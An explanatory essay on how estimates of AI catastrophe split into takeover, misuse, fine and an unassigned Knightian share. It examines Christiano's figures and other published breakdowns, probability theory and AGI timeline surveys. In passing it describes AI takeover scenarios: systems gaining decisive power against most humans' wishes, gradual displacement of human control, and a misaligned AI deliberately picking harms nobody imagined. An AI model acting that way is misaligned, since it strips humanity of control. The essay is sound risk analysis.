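# Splitting a catastrophic-risk estimate into takeover, misuse, fine and an unassigned share for Knightian uncertainty

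## What does it mean to leave part of a risk estimate unassigned?

People who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence often sum up their view in one number, the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. This number is informally called p(doom), and people who give one often leave "catastrophe" undefined. Some analysts instead give separate probabilities for AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power against the wishes of humans; misuse, in which people cause the catastrophe by using AI as a tool; and things turning out fine. They leave the rest of the 100% unassigned because they think they know too little to place it anywhere.

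People who leave part of a risk estimate unassigned usually call that part Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty for which they think nobody can give a well-founded probability. The term comes from Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), a book about why businesses make money.

Here is an illustrative estimate of this kind. It is nobody's actual forecast.

- Takeover: 15%
- Misuse: 10%
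- Fine: 45%
- Unassigned: 30%

Takeover, misuse and fine are outcomes, and by giving each a figure the speaker claims that what they know supports that much confidence in it. The remaining 30% describes the state of the speaker's own knowledge rather than an outcome. They have found no good grounds for assigning this part of their confidence to any of the three. If "catastrophe" means takeover or misuse, the speaker has put 25% on catastrophe and 45% on its absence, and has left the other 30% undivided.

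### A single number, a four-way forecast and the split

Someone whose p(doom) is 25% has implicitly put 75% on there being no catastrophe, because the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 100%. The speaker in the illustrative example also puts 25% on catastrophe but only 45% on fine, leaving 30% unassigned. This speaker has no obvious single p(doom). Counting the whole unassigned share as safe gives 25%, and counting it all as catastrophe gives 55% (one formal theory calls these two figures Belief and Plausibility).

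*Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (Ngo, 2023), a post about how people talk past each other on AI risk, suggests stating such views in the form "X% true, Y% false, Z% Knightian uncertainty". Ngo admits that people, himself included, often round this off by counting Z against whichever side they think has the burden of proof. He calls the habit unprincipled, and it can lead two people with exactly the same opinions to report different risks. With the illustrative figures, someone who thinks the burden lies on those who predict catastrophe would report a p(doom) of 25%, while someone who thinks it lies on those who predict that all will be well would report 55%.

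An ordinary four-way forecast can have the same numbers as an estimate with an unassigned share. Suppose a forecaster gives takeover 15%, misuse 10%, fine 45%, and puts the last 30% on a long halt, in which governments stop AI development and keep it stopped. People can bet on a long halt, watch for early signs of it, and check decades later whether it happened. They can't do this with an unassigned share, because it isn't an outcome.

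The same goes for a catch-all outcome, "anything not on the list". It is vague, but a forecaster who gives it 30% is still predicting a 30% chance that something not on the list will happen. Someone who leaves 30% unassigned makes no such prediction, and their estimate allows that the whole 30% could belong to "fine".

### Why the shares would normally add up

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, given as a number from 0 to 1, so 15% is a credence of 0.15. A partition is a list of outcomes of which exactly one must happen. Suppose for now that takeover and misuse cannot both happen, and that "fine" means neither of them happens. Then takeover, misuse and fine form a partition.

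Cuzzolin (2021), in *Uncertainty measures*, a survey of competing theories of uncertainty, sets out the standard rules of probability, which go back to the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. An impossible event has probability 0. The event that something or other on the complete list happens has probability 1. And if two events exclude each other, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. For a partition it follows that

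P(takeover) + P(misuse) + P(fine) = P(takeover or misuse or fine) = 1.

The illustrative shares come to 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.70.

Why should anyone's confidence have to obey a rule about addition? A well-known answer, which Cuzzolin traces to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, goes through betting. A person with credence p in an event must accept any bet on it with gain c(p − 1) if the event happens and cp if it does not, where an opponent picks the stake c and may make it positive or negative. Take p = 0.15 for takeover and c = $100. The speaker gains $15 if there is no takeover and loses $85 if there is one, exactly as if they had sold, for $15, a ticket that pays $100 on takeover. With c = −$100 they have bought the ticket instead. (Collecting on a takeover ticket might be difficult. The bets are a test of whether someone's numbers fit together, and nobody has to place them.)

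If the opponent buys a $100 ticket on each named outcome at the speaker's prices, the tickets cost $15 + $10 + $45 = $70. One of them must pay out, so the speaker pays $100 and loses $30 whatever happens, which is exactly the 30% left unassigned.

So the speaker cannot mean 15%, 10% and 45% as prices at which they would both buy and sell bets on each outcome. They could avoid the loss by agreeing to buy at those prices but refusing to sell, but then the figures would no longer be credences in de Finetti's sense. Whether a rational person may refuse to sell is disputed, but in either case leaving 30% unassigned changes what the other figures mean.

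### Randomness and ignorance

The distinction between chance and ignorance matters, but it does not correspond to the division between the assigned and unassigned shares.

Dent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *The use of multiple models within an organisation*, use a coin to distinguish randomness from ignorance. The outcome of a single toss is random, and no experiment will reduce that uncertainty, which is called aleatoric. Uncertainty about whether the coin is fair is epistemic. It comes from ignorance, and a person can learn more by further experiment. Cuzzolin uses the example of a gambler at a fair roulette wheel, who cannot foresee the next number but knows how often each number will come up in the long run. If the same gambler faces ten doors with a differently weighted wheel behind each, they no longer know which game they are playing.

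People can assign a probability to an event even when they are ignorant of the odds. Knight imagines an urn of red and black balls. One man knows that it holds three red balls for every black one, while another knows only that it holds both colours. Knight concedes that the second man, if he has to bet, must treat the chances as equal, which gives him a usable probability of one half based only on ignorance. Dent and colleagues add that for a single toss of a coin that may be biased, the randomness of the toss and ignorance about the bias combine into uncertainty about one event, and a person needs some way of handling them together.

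The arrival of advanced AI is much more like that single toss than like a long run at the roulette table. Most of the illustrative speaker's uncertainty about it is ignorance, and a good deal of that ignorance must already be included in the 15% for takeover. To keep 30% apart, the speaker must also believe that some of their ignorance is so severe that they have no basis for even a rough personal number. Dent and colleagues describe a related idea, "deep uncertainty", which covers ignorance that people have little hope of agreeing how to quantify. But disagreement between people is different from one person having no basis for a number, for which people usually cite Knight.

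### What Knight actually said

Knight wanted to explain why some firms earn more than their costs, when perfect competition should push prices down to the level of costs. Chance alone could not explain it. A champagne producer who knows roughly what proportion of bottles will burst can count the loss as a cost, like wages, and pass it on to customers. Fire insurance does the same for people who own one building each, by pooling their losses. Knight argued that profit comes from uncertainty that nobody can pool in this way. He therefore used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. People can measure a risk because they know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, but under uncertainty there is generally no such group, because the situation is "in a high degree unique".

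Behind this pair of terms stands a list of three kinds of probability judgment:

1. *A priori* probability, which a person can calculate from general principles. The chance of a six with a perfect die is one in six, and it would be silly to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to find out.
2. Statistical probability, which a person can get only by counting past cases. Nobody can work out from first principles how many buildings in a town will burn down.
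3. Estimates, where there is no valid basis for sorting cases into groups at all. Knight's example is a manufacturer who is thinking of enlarging his factory. There are not enough factories like his, in circumstances like his, to make a table from.

AI takeover plainly belongs with what Knight calls estimates, but he allows every gradation between a well-defined group of fire hazards and a judgment about a single case. He points out that nothing is absolutely unique, so a person can always form a class of cases by defining similarity loosely enough. Someone could, for instance, class advanced AI with earlier powerful technologies, though the resulting frequency might be a poor guide to the risk of takeover.

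According to Knight, the manufacturer still makes two judgments of probability. He forms his best estimate of how the extension will turn out, then judges how likely that estimate is to be correct. Knight insists on keeping these judgments apart and criticizes the economist Irving Fisher for conflating them. Elsewhere in the book, Knight describes the uncertainty a person ends up feeling as the product of the two ratios. In the illustrative example, a speaker whose best picture of the future included about a 21% chance of takeover, and who was 70% confident in that picture, would arrive at 0.21 × 0.70, or roughly 15%.

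Knight is harsh about the standing of such numbers. They have the same form as a probability, a proper fraction, but he thinks it "meaningless and fatally misleading" to treat them as the objective chance that a judgment is right. Nowhere in this does he forbid people to make them. He holds that most of the decisions of ordinary life rest on estimates, and that when someone faces a single case on its own, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. (He thinks few cases are really that isolated. The exception he names is a decision that stakes a person's whole fortune or life, which is not far from what people fear about AI.)

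An analyst who puts the probability of AI doom at 33% or 90% is therefore doing something Knight described and expected. Knight did not forbid giving a number under Knightian uncertainty, as some critics of such estimates do.

The stronger reading is common nonetheless. *Disentangling some important forecasting concepts terms*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes professors who taught its writer that Knightian uncertainty is an inability to assign probabilities, and raises the possibility that they had misread Knight. Economists disagree about this reading too. *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty* (LeRoy and Singell, 1987) argues that it is mistaken, and that Knight accepted that people act as if they had personal probabilities for everything. On its account, Knight used "uncertainty" to mean a situation in which insurance markets collapse, either because insured people grow careless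 or because the people most likely to claim are the most eager to buy insurance.

SUERF's *Radical uncertainty*, a note from a European forum on money and finance, takes the opposite view. It cites Knight and John Maynard Keynes to argue that people do not have such probabilities and that rational people decline to bet on most things. Its example is the outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019. Many people expected a pandemic at some point, but the note holds that it makes no sense to ask how likely one was to start in that place in that month.

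Knight's text counts against the SUERF reading on one point, since he says explicitly that the businessman judges the probability of his estimate being right. It is less clear that LeRoy and Singell are right about insurance, because where Knight defines uncertainty, he attributes it to the uniqueness of the case and doesn't mention careless policyholders. Dent and colleagues draw a more modest lesson, which seems the safest. They warn against citing Knight as an authority for the rule that nobody can use probability where uncertainty is "unmeasurable". They add that if the objection is that the probabilities would be subjective, it applies equally to any other way of putting numbers on the same uncertainty.

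### The puzzle

That last remark applies to the unassigned share, because 30% is a number too. Suppose the speaker says that nobody can give a well-founded probability for part of the question about AI catastrophe, and puts that part at 30%. A listener can then ask where the 30% came from.

If the unassigned 30% is a probability, it has to be the probability of some outcome. The natural candidate is that events take a course the speaker has not thought of, and Knight himself leaves room for events so revolutionary that failing to foresee them can hardly be called an error of judgment. That reading turns the unassigned share into a catch-all outcome, so the speaker has made an ordinary four-way forecast. If the 30% is not a probability, it is hard to see why it should add up to 100% with the other three figures, or why 30% would be a better answer than 20% or 50%.

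Ngo raises the objection himself and replies that there is no contradiction as long as the figure rests on the kind of evidence that supports a person's model of the world, such as how many of their predictions have come true, rather than on the model's contents. This is close to Knight's second judgment, the manufacturer's opinion of how reliable his own opinion is. Knight thought people could form such opinions and even express them as fractions, but he did not think the fractions measured anything objective. A speaker who says "30%" still has to explain how a record of past predictions, mostly about other things, yields that figure for a catastrophe that has never happened.

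## How are takeover, misuse and fine defined, and what do published breakdowns look like?

The size of the unassigned share depends partly on how the speaker defines the other outcomes. Suppose a faulty AI system starts a nuclear war by accident. No AI has taken over and nobody has misused one, but few people would call the result fine. If the illustrative speaker left the last 30% unassigned partly because of such wars, they could reduce that share by adding an outcome to their list, without learning anything new about AI.

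Published figures often rest on loose definitions. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, collects such figures in its *List of p(doom) values*. It explains that p(doom) most often refers to AI taking over from humanity, but can also refer to a new biological weapon killing a large part of the population, a cyberattack causing social collapse, or AI causing a nuclear war. Many of the figures come without a date.

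One person's p(doom) can vary with the definition of "doom". In *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low, what scenarios make up*, a forum thread about what people expect if AI does not destroy humanity, one contributor gives a single-digit percentage probability that AI systems will suddenly take over and quickly kill everyone. The same contributor gives a higher probability for human extinction or disempowerment from any cause, especially over very long periods.

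### A published estimate with all four figures

At least one person has published figures for takeover, misuse, fine and Knightian uncertainty together, in a reply to a 2023 post by Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people want). Supposing that either people solve alignment or an AI takes over the world, the commenter gave 60% to people solving alignment first and 40% to an AI taking over first. They saw no strong argument for any particular misuse disaster, but expected AI to be very good at designing weapons, so they put 10% on misuse that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. They then put 33% on Knightian uncertainty.

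The results were takeover 24%, doom 31%, fine 36%, and 33% with question marks for a label. The reply does not show the calculation, but these steps reproduce it:

1. Set aside 33% as Knightian, which leaves 67%.
2. Give misuse a tenth of that, 0.10 × 67% = 6.7%, which leaves 60.3%.
3. Give takeover 0.40 × 60.3% = 24.1%.
4. Give fine 0.60 × 60.3% = 36.2%.

Doom is takeover plus misuse, 30.8%, and the four shares add up to 100%.

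Setting the 33% aside first reduces the probability of every other outcome by a third. This is a substantial assumption, and the writer doesn't argue for it. Without the Knightian share, the same method would have given takeover 36%, misuse 10% and fine 54%. Someone who thought their ignorance mainly concerned the good outcomes might have taken the whole 33% out of fine, leaving 46% for doom and 21% for fine.

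The writer describes the 33% as the chance that what happens will not fit any of their categories very well. Despite the Knightian label, this share is a catch-all outcome, so the estimate is an ordinary four-way forecast with nothing left unassigned. The writer also thinks explicit numbers are of little use on this subject, except to convey that AI takeover could really happen and is not an exotic scenario.

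### Christiano's 2023 breakdown

Christiano's own post contains no Knightian share. He wanted to answer several versions of the question about bad outcomes in one place, and his answers overlap so much that *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reprints them alongside charts. By "powerful AI" he means AI that makes human labor obsolete. He gives three main figures:

- AI takeover: 22%. This consists of 15% for humans building AI systems that take over, and 7% for those systems not taking over but building even smarter AI, with a takeover further down the line.
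- Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI: 20%. This consists of 11% for deaths because of a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism.
- Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI: 46%. This consists of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for going wrong in some other way while technology changes very fast. His examples are people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments.

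The three main figures come to 88%, but that total means nothing. The 11% for deaths in a takeover is part of both the 22% and the 20%, and the 46% already contains all of the 22% and the 9%. To see how Christiano divides up the future, a reader has to regroup his figures into outcomes that exclude one another:

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Takeover, and most humans die within ten years | 11% |
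| Takeover, and most humans survive those ten years | 11% |
| No takeover, but most humans die within ten years | 9% |
| Neither of these, but humanity irreversibly damages its future | 15% |
| Everything else | 54% |

Christiano's last figure is 100% minus 46%. It covers every future in which humanity has not irreversibly ruined its prospects within ten years of powerful AI, which includes more than the futures that turn out fine. Some of these futures are wonderful, but the figure also includes those in which a war kills a third of humanity and the survivors rebuild, or in which humanity ruins its prospects in the eleventh year.

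A lasting personal dictatorship is harder to place. One ruler might use AI to stay in power for centuries while keeping most people comfortable. Many people would refuse to call this future good but might also hesitate to call it irreversibly messed up, so a breakdown with only those two categories would leave it out. Christiano's breakdown has room for it because his 54% covers every outcome outside the 46%, whether or not that outcome is good. A harsh dictatorship would presumably count as a permanent dystopia and fall in his 15%, while a mild one could fall in either the 15% or the 54%.

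His list also doesn't give a separate figure for misuse. Terrorism with AI-designed weapons is misuse, a war might be, and people driving themselves crazy probably isn't. Misuse could have any share from 0% to 24%, depending on how much of the 9% and the 15% comes from people using AI as a tool. If "fine" meant only the absence of takeover and misuse, its share could be anywhere from 54% to 78%.

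Christiano is not very confident in these numbers. He tells readers to treat them as having "0.5 significant figures" and says he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Someone else this unsure might have left a third of the total unassigned, but Christiano assigns all of it, so a person can be very uncertain about AI without having an unassigned share.

### Estimates that divide only the bad outcomes

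David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad, until recently directed a research program on safe AI at ARIA, a British government funding agency. In 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast episode, he put his p(doom) at less than 5%, down from the seventies in 2022. He divides what remains into five dangers:

- He may simply be wrong that AI systems naturally tend toward wisdom.
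- Solar farms may compete with food crops for land.
- Someone may use AI for a catastrophic biological attack.
- A military may strike first with an unproven superweapon.
- Two powerful and violent coalitions may go to war.

The episode notes give no figures for the five, so a listener cannot work out davidad's separate estimates for takeover and misuse. The biological attack is plainly misuse, and if he is wrong about wisdom, the likely result is something like takeover. The first strike would count as misuse if AI supplied the weapon. Competition for farmland fits neither definition, because it could starve people without anyone seizing power or using AI as a weapon.

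Another way to divide the bad outcomes is to use p(doom) for only one of them. A critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, puts p(doom) at 2.6%, counting only cases where misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, kills or disempowers everyone. The critic gives a separate probability for people using AI to cause human extinction. Christiano's 22% for takeover is therefore a closer match to the 2.6% than his 46% is, and it is about eight times as large. Using the 46% would make him seem almost eighteen times as worried as the critic. The 2.6% is also only a lower bound on the critic's total probability of catastrophe, because other routes can only add to it.

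### How good does "fine" have to be?

Writers on AI risk set very different standards for a good outcome. Yudkowsky set a demanding one for a prediction market where people bet on why AI might have an "okay" outcome. An okay future must achieve at least 20% of the value of the best attainable future, and the people alive today must escape death and other awful fates. Suppose everyone now living has a long and happy life, but humanity achieves only a tenth of the value it could have. That future is not okay by Yudkowsky's standard, though a person who cared only about survival would call it fine.

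Takeover without extinction causes similar disagreement. One participant in a discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book puts about 95% on AI takeover if someone builds superintelligence soon, but only 10–30% on everyone dying if a takeover happens. Together, these estimates imply a 9.5–28.5% chance that everyone dies. In the remaining takeovers, people survive but AI systems keep almost all of the reachable universe for themselves. The participant considers this neither "doom" in the central sense nor a good outcome that a sane civilization should bring about. Under these estimates, a forecast with only the categories "everyone dies" and "fine" would count most takeovers as fine.

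The good outcomes are no easier to divide than the bad ones. For the same market, Rob Bensinger grouped the possible reasons for success under tags, and at one point bettors gave 52% to a slowdown in AI development, 49% to a huge effort on alignment and 48% to slow and gradual gains in capability. Those three alone add up to more than 100% because several tags can apply to the same success. A world that slowed AI development, for example, might well make a huge effort on alignment too. Because of this overlap, nobody could use the percentages to divide the illustrative speaker's 45% for fine.

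### What a usable list of outcomes needs

The unassigned share of an estimate is meaningful only if the named outcomes cover every possibility without overlapping. Otherwise its size depends on double counting and missing outcomes as well as on what the speaker knows.

Overlap makes the leftover amount too small. Suppose a person releases an AI system on purpose with instructions to seize power, and it succeeds and then rules over everyone. This is misuse, because a person caused it, and also takeover, because AI systems end up in power. Suppose the illustrative speaker gives this scenario 3% and has counted it in both the 15% for takeover and the 10% for misuse. The probability of catastrophe is then

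15% + 10% − 3% = 22%,

and the amount left over is 100% − 22% − 45% = 33%, although the speaker reported 30%.

The speaker could remove the overlap by classifying cases either by who holds power at the end, which makes the deliberate release a takeover, or by who started the events, which makes it misuse. A government deciding who may use powerful AI would probably care more about who starts a catastrophe. For most other purposes, classifying by who ends up in power seems better, because whether humans can still recover depends on it. Under that rule, misuse means a catastrophe that people cause with AI without an AI takeover.

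Gaps in the list have the opposite effect and make the leftover amount too large, as with the accidental nuclear war. The speaker cannot close every gap by thinking of more scenarios. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can fully enumerate the relevant events for the most advanced AI. But a list does not have to describe every event in order to cover it. If "fine" means that neither takeover nor misuse happens, the three outcomes cover everything, including events that nobody has thought of. (Whether a person can have a sensible credence in such an outcome is a separate matter.)

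A drawback of this definition is that an accidental nuclear war counts as fine. Someone who finds this absurd can add "other catastrophe" as a fourth named outcome and narrow "fine" to exclude it. Its share may not be small, since most of Christiano's 15% for people going crazy, permanent dystopias and unwise commitments would belong there, along with some of his 9% for deaths without a takeover. A speaker who adds this outcome must also give it a share and decide whether to take that share from fine or from the unassigned part.

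#### Dates

Without a deadline, nobody could establish that things had turned out fine, because a takeover might still happen later. Extending the deadline cannot lower the probability of catastrophe, so two forecasters who agree completely may give different figures if their deadlines differ.

Christiano's deadline is ten years after powerful AI arrives, while Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, uses a calendar date. Buterin has put his p(doom) at about 12% and the probability of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, which implies at least a 75% chance that doom, if it comes, includes extinction by 2050. One reader compared this with Christiano's figures, in which most humans die within ten years in at most 20 of every 46 bad futures, or about 43%. The comparison is only rough. If powerful AI arrived in 2045 and killed everyone in 2054, the deaths would fall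 within Christiano's ten years but after Buterin's 2050.

The time frames in Christiano's own list do not quite match either. He gives no deadline for his 22% takeover estimate, yet includes all of it in the 46%, which covers only ten years. When a reader asked about this, he replied that he expects nearly all of the takeover risk to fall within those ten years, and that his views are not precise enough to distinguish that risk from the total takeover risk.

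A forecast also depends on whether it accounts for what people will do about the danger. Christiano's figures include the efforts he expects people to make. If nobody tried to avoid a takeover, he would raise his estimate for takeover by human-built systems from 15% to about 50%.

#### Severity

Misuse needs a severity threshold more than the other outcomes do. Criminals already use AI to commit fraud, so without a threshold the probability of misuse is 100%. The threshold could be a number of deaths, but that would exclude tyrannies that kill few people, so the definition may also need to include permanent loss of freedom.

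The choice of threshold can roughly halve a takeover forecast. In the 2023 reply with all four figures, the writer thought that many people would go on to live reasonable lives in about half of the imagined takeovers. Excluding those cases reduces the takeover figure from 24% to 12%, and adding the 6.7% for misuse gives about 19%. This is consistent with the writer's own estimate of 15–20% for everyone dying, compared with 31% for doom.

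Christiano's list uses two different thresholds for the same 9%. It first appears as the probability that most humans die without a takeover, where "most" means more than half. In the breakdown of the 46%, it appears as "additional extinction probability". A plague that killed 60% of humanity would meet the first description but not the second. Christiano later acknowledged that he had treated the two as about equally likely, and was unsure how close their probabilities were.

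With a date and a severity added, the outcomes in the illustrative estimate might read as follows:

- **Takeover:** by the end of 2100, AI systems have come to hold decisive power against the wishes of most humans, and no group of humans can take it back.
- **Misuse:** by the same date, people using AI as a tool have killed at least a tenth of humanity or set up a tyranny that nobody can remove, and there has been no takeover.
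- **Fine:** neither of these has happened by the end of 2100.

Another speaker might choose 2050, or half of humanity. What they choose matters less than choosing it before they assign the percentages, because someone who picks the threshold afterwards can make almost any figure look right.

### Borderline cases

Suppose the head of a government hands the police and the army over to AI systems that obey only him, and uses them to abolish elections for good. This is misuse rather than takeover because the AI systems are following his orders. The clause about tyranny in the definitions above makes it count even if he kills nobody, whereas a threshold based only on deaths would put that case under "fine". The philosopher Will MacAskill, who gives 1–40% as an example range for the risk from AI takeover, lists human coups and concentration of power among the other challenges on an existential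 scale. People who worry about such coups would therefore want a separate share for them, or at least to know which share includes them.

Misuse becomes takeover if the ruler dies and his AI systems go on enforcing orders that most people would like to change but nobody alive can. Decisive power has then passed to the AI systems, although they never rebelled. The estimate has to count the case as takeover if the ruler dies in 2090, but as misuse if he dies in 2110, after the deadline. Any estimate with a deadline will produce some cases like this, though it seems odd for the classification to depend on when the ruler dies.

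Humans might also lose their influence gradually. Companies could replace their managers with AI systems that do the job better, and governments could do the same with their officials, without anyone seizing power. In the discussion under *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low, what scenarios make up*, one participant suggests judging whether humans are still in control of such a world by asking whether some group of them could still change the direction of civilization if they wanted to. If no group could, AI systems hold decisive power.

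Whether a gradual loss of influence is a takeover depends on how one reads "against the wishes of most humans", since people may agree to every step and still dislike the result. It seems more sensible to go by what people want at the end than by what they agreed to along the way, because someone who regrets the outcome and cannot reverse it is in much the same position however it came about. Under that reading, the loss is a takeover if most people would undo it, and not otherwise.

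Davidad's views show how much an estimate can depend on these definitions. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he thinks it "one hundred percent inevitable" that biological humans will gradually lose their power, but he does not think this is necessarily bad, so his p(doom) can still be less than 5%. Christiano, by contrast, includes every takeover in his 46%, even though he accepts that life after one might not be objectively terrible. Someone who shared davidad's predictions but regarded any permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe would have to report a p(doom) of nearly 100%.

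A speaker who cannot decide between these readings should not put gradual loss of influence into the unassigned share, because they are unsure what to call the outcome but may still know how likely it is. If they give it a 20% probability, they can list that 20% on its own line and let readers decide whether to call it a catastrophe.

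## What can the unassigned share stand for?

Two speakers can agree on every definition and both leave 30% unassigned, yet mean different things by that 30%. One may expect an outcome that isn't on the list, while the other may have no expectation at all. The unassigned share can mean at least five things, and a listener can usually find out which one a speaker means by asking.

| What the 30% stands for | A question that would reveal it |
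|---|---|
| An outcome that is not on the list | Do you think there is a 30% chance that none of the named outcomes happens? |
| An outcome that is mixed or still undecided at the stated date | With a complete history of the world up to that date, might you still be unable to say which outcome had happened? |
| The chance that the speaker's model is wrong | If you became certain that your reasoning was sound, would the 30% disappear? |
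| Missing evidence | Is there something you would need to find out, and do you have no expectation about how it would turn out? |
| A refusal to narrow a range of probabilities | Does every figure from 15% to 45% for takeover seem acceptable to you, with none of them better than the rest? |

A speaker may answer yes to several of these, and would then ideally say how much of the 30% belongs to each.

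### An outcome that is not on the list

If the unassigned share stands for unlisted outcomes, "fine" has to mean more than the absence of takeover and misuse. It could mean a future in which most people live well and freely. An accidental nuclear war would then be an unlisted outcome, and so would a disaster nobody has thought of.

Philosophers of science have a similar difficulty with the catch-all hypothesis. A scientist who compares several theories can't be sure that the true one is among them, and may want to keep some probability for "none of these". But to test a theory, the scientist has to estimate how likely the evidence would be if the theory were true, which isn't possible for a theory nobody has stated.

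*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) uses the example of a food inspector who orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests each one for salmonella. She assumes that a dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive. The probability of this is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and one in 3,125 for a careless one. If she started out thinking the two equally likely, she should now be almost certain that the kitchen is careless.

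But five positives would be very surprising even in a careless kitchen, and she begins to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated. Contaminated strips would always give five positives. If she gives this hypothesis the same starting probability as the others, it is now 1/0.00032 = 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Her near-certainty had depended on assuming that one of her two original hypotheses was true.

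The starting probability of a new hypothesis could come from the catch-all. The philosopher John Earman discussed "shaving off" a piece of the catch-all whenever someone proposes a new theory, which leaves the older theories' probabilities unchanged. He was dissatisfied with this approach, partly because later theories would get smaller and smaller pieces. Abner Shimony had suggested in 1970 that people should not give the catch-all a number at all.

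Wenmackers and Romeijn work out two ways of following Shimony. In the "vocal" version, a person writes the probability of the catch-all as an unknown, τ, and multiplies the probability of every stated hypothesis by 1 − τ. In the "silent" version, the person leaves out the catch-all and gives only probabilities conditional on one of the stated hypotheses being true.

The illustrative estimate fits the vocal version. Assuming one of the three named outcomes happens, the speaker's probabilities are 21.4% (15/70) for takeover, 14.3% for misuse and 64.3% for fine. Multiplying each by 1 − τ, with τ = 0.30, gives back 15%, 10% and 45%. Wenmackers and Romeijn would object only to the 0.30. Without it, the speaker can still say that takeover is one and a half times as likely as misuse, because the ratio is the same for any τ, but not how likely takeover is.

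Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this drawback as part of keeping an open mind, but it is a serious one for anyone who wants to know how much to worry about AI. Their proposal also has a technical weakness. Under standard conditions, someone who learns by the usual Bayesian rule will, with enough evidence, come to agree with the true hypothesis. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that the proposal loses this guarantee, and offers a version that restores a form of it.

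Shimony's advice seems better suited to theories than to outcomes. "Some theory that nobody has stated" makes no definite predictions, but people could check in 2101 whether any of the named outcomes had happened by the end of 2100. A forecaster could also look at how often earlier lists of possible outcomes left out what eventually happened. That record would be a rough guide at best, but people make ordinary forecasts from this sort of evidence, and a forecaster could use it without any idea of what the unlisted outcome would be.

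#### Making the list longer

*Dark Speculation* proposes a practical way to shrink the catch-all. It treats an incomplete list of possible events as a worse problem than Knightian uncertainty, under which people can at least list the events. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined.

The procedure is modeled on an exercise the US government runs for terrorism insurance. The government sent insurers a detailed scenario in which a car bomb spreads radioactive cesium over part of Atlanta, and asked them to estimate their losses. *Dark Speculation* sketches a similar scenario for AI, in which a terrorist uses an AI model to design a cheap nerve agent, makes five vials in a laboratory, and leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars. Five thousand people ride in those cars before the city shuts the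 system down.

One round of the procedure would go as follows:

1. An agency writes a detailed story about a single catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, whose job is to price insurance, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for catastrophes that have really occurred.
4. The agency combines the figures for observed and imagined catastrophes into one estimate of the risk.
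5. It publishes the story and the estimates, and then begins again with a new story.

Each story adds its expected frequency multiplied by its average loss. A hypothetical catastrophe that happens once in a thousand years and costs $50 billion adds $50 million a year. An analyst who skips the exercise might still notice the risk by chance, with probability π. On average, the analyst then leaves out (1 − π) × $50 million a year, or $40 million if π is one in five.

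The agency writes the stories and the underwriters estimate their frequencies, so even a gripping story can get a frequency close to zero. But there is nothing to check the underwriters' estimates against unless the catastrophe happens. *Dark Speculation* also mentions that an AI system with bad goals might deliberately choose harms that people had not imagined, so the agency might have to keep some of its stories secret.

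The combined estimate leaves out unimagined catastrophes. Each new story describes one of them, but the procedure doesn't estimate how many remain or how likely they are. Analysts who had written a hundred stories might even become too confident that they had thought of nearly everything. A speaker could use the procedure to move some of the 30% onto named outcomes, but not to show that 30% was the right amount to begin with.

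### An outcome still undecided at the stated date

At the end of 2100, AI systems might govern half the world's countries and people the other half, with neither side able to defeat the other. If "fine" only requires that no takeover or misuse has happened yet, this world counts as fine. Someone who reserves "fine" for a securely safe future may put it in the unassigned share instead.

A more common reason for an undecided outcome is that very capable AI might not have arrived by the deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that separated this possibility from timing. The institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, how likely it was that most members of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It then asked when this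 would happen if it did.

The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

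It would be easy to read the experts' answer as an even chance of AGI by 2050. But the date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so the reader has to multiply by the 80%:

| Date | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 0.80 × 25% = 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 0.80 × 50% = 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 0.80 × 75% = 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065. The calculation is approximate because it multiplies medians from separate questions, so the result may not match what any single expert believes. The dates may also be too late. The same experts predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person about 3.4 hours. One model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

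The other 20% is the probability that most of the panel won't agree before 2100 that AGI exists. This is an ordinary prediction, not an unassigned share. Under the broad definition of "fine", most of this 20% counts as fine, though people could still cause a catastrophe with weaker AI.

Someone who leaves part of the 30% unassigned because AGI may never arrive is probably counting the same doubt twice. Suppose that a takeover requires AGI, and that the illustrative speaker agrees with the experts' 80%. Then

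P(takeover) = P(AGI) × P(takeover, if there is AGI) = 0.80 × 18.75% = 15%.

The 15% already allows for the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive.

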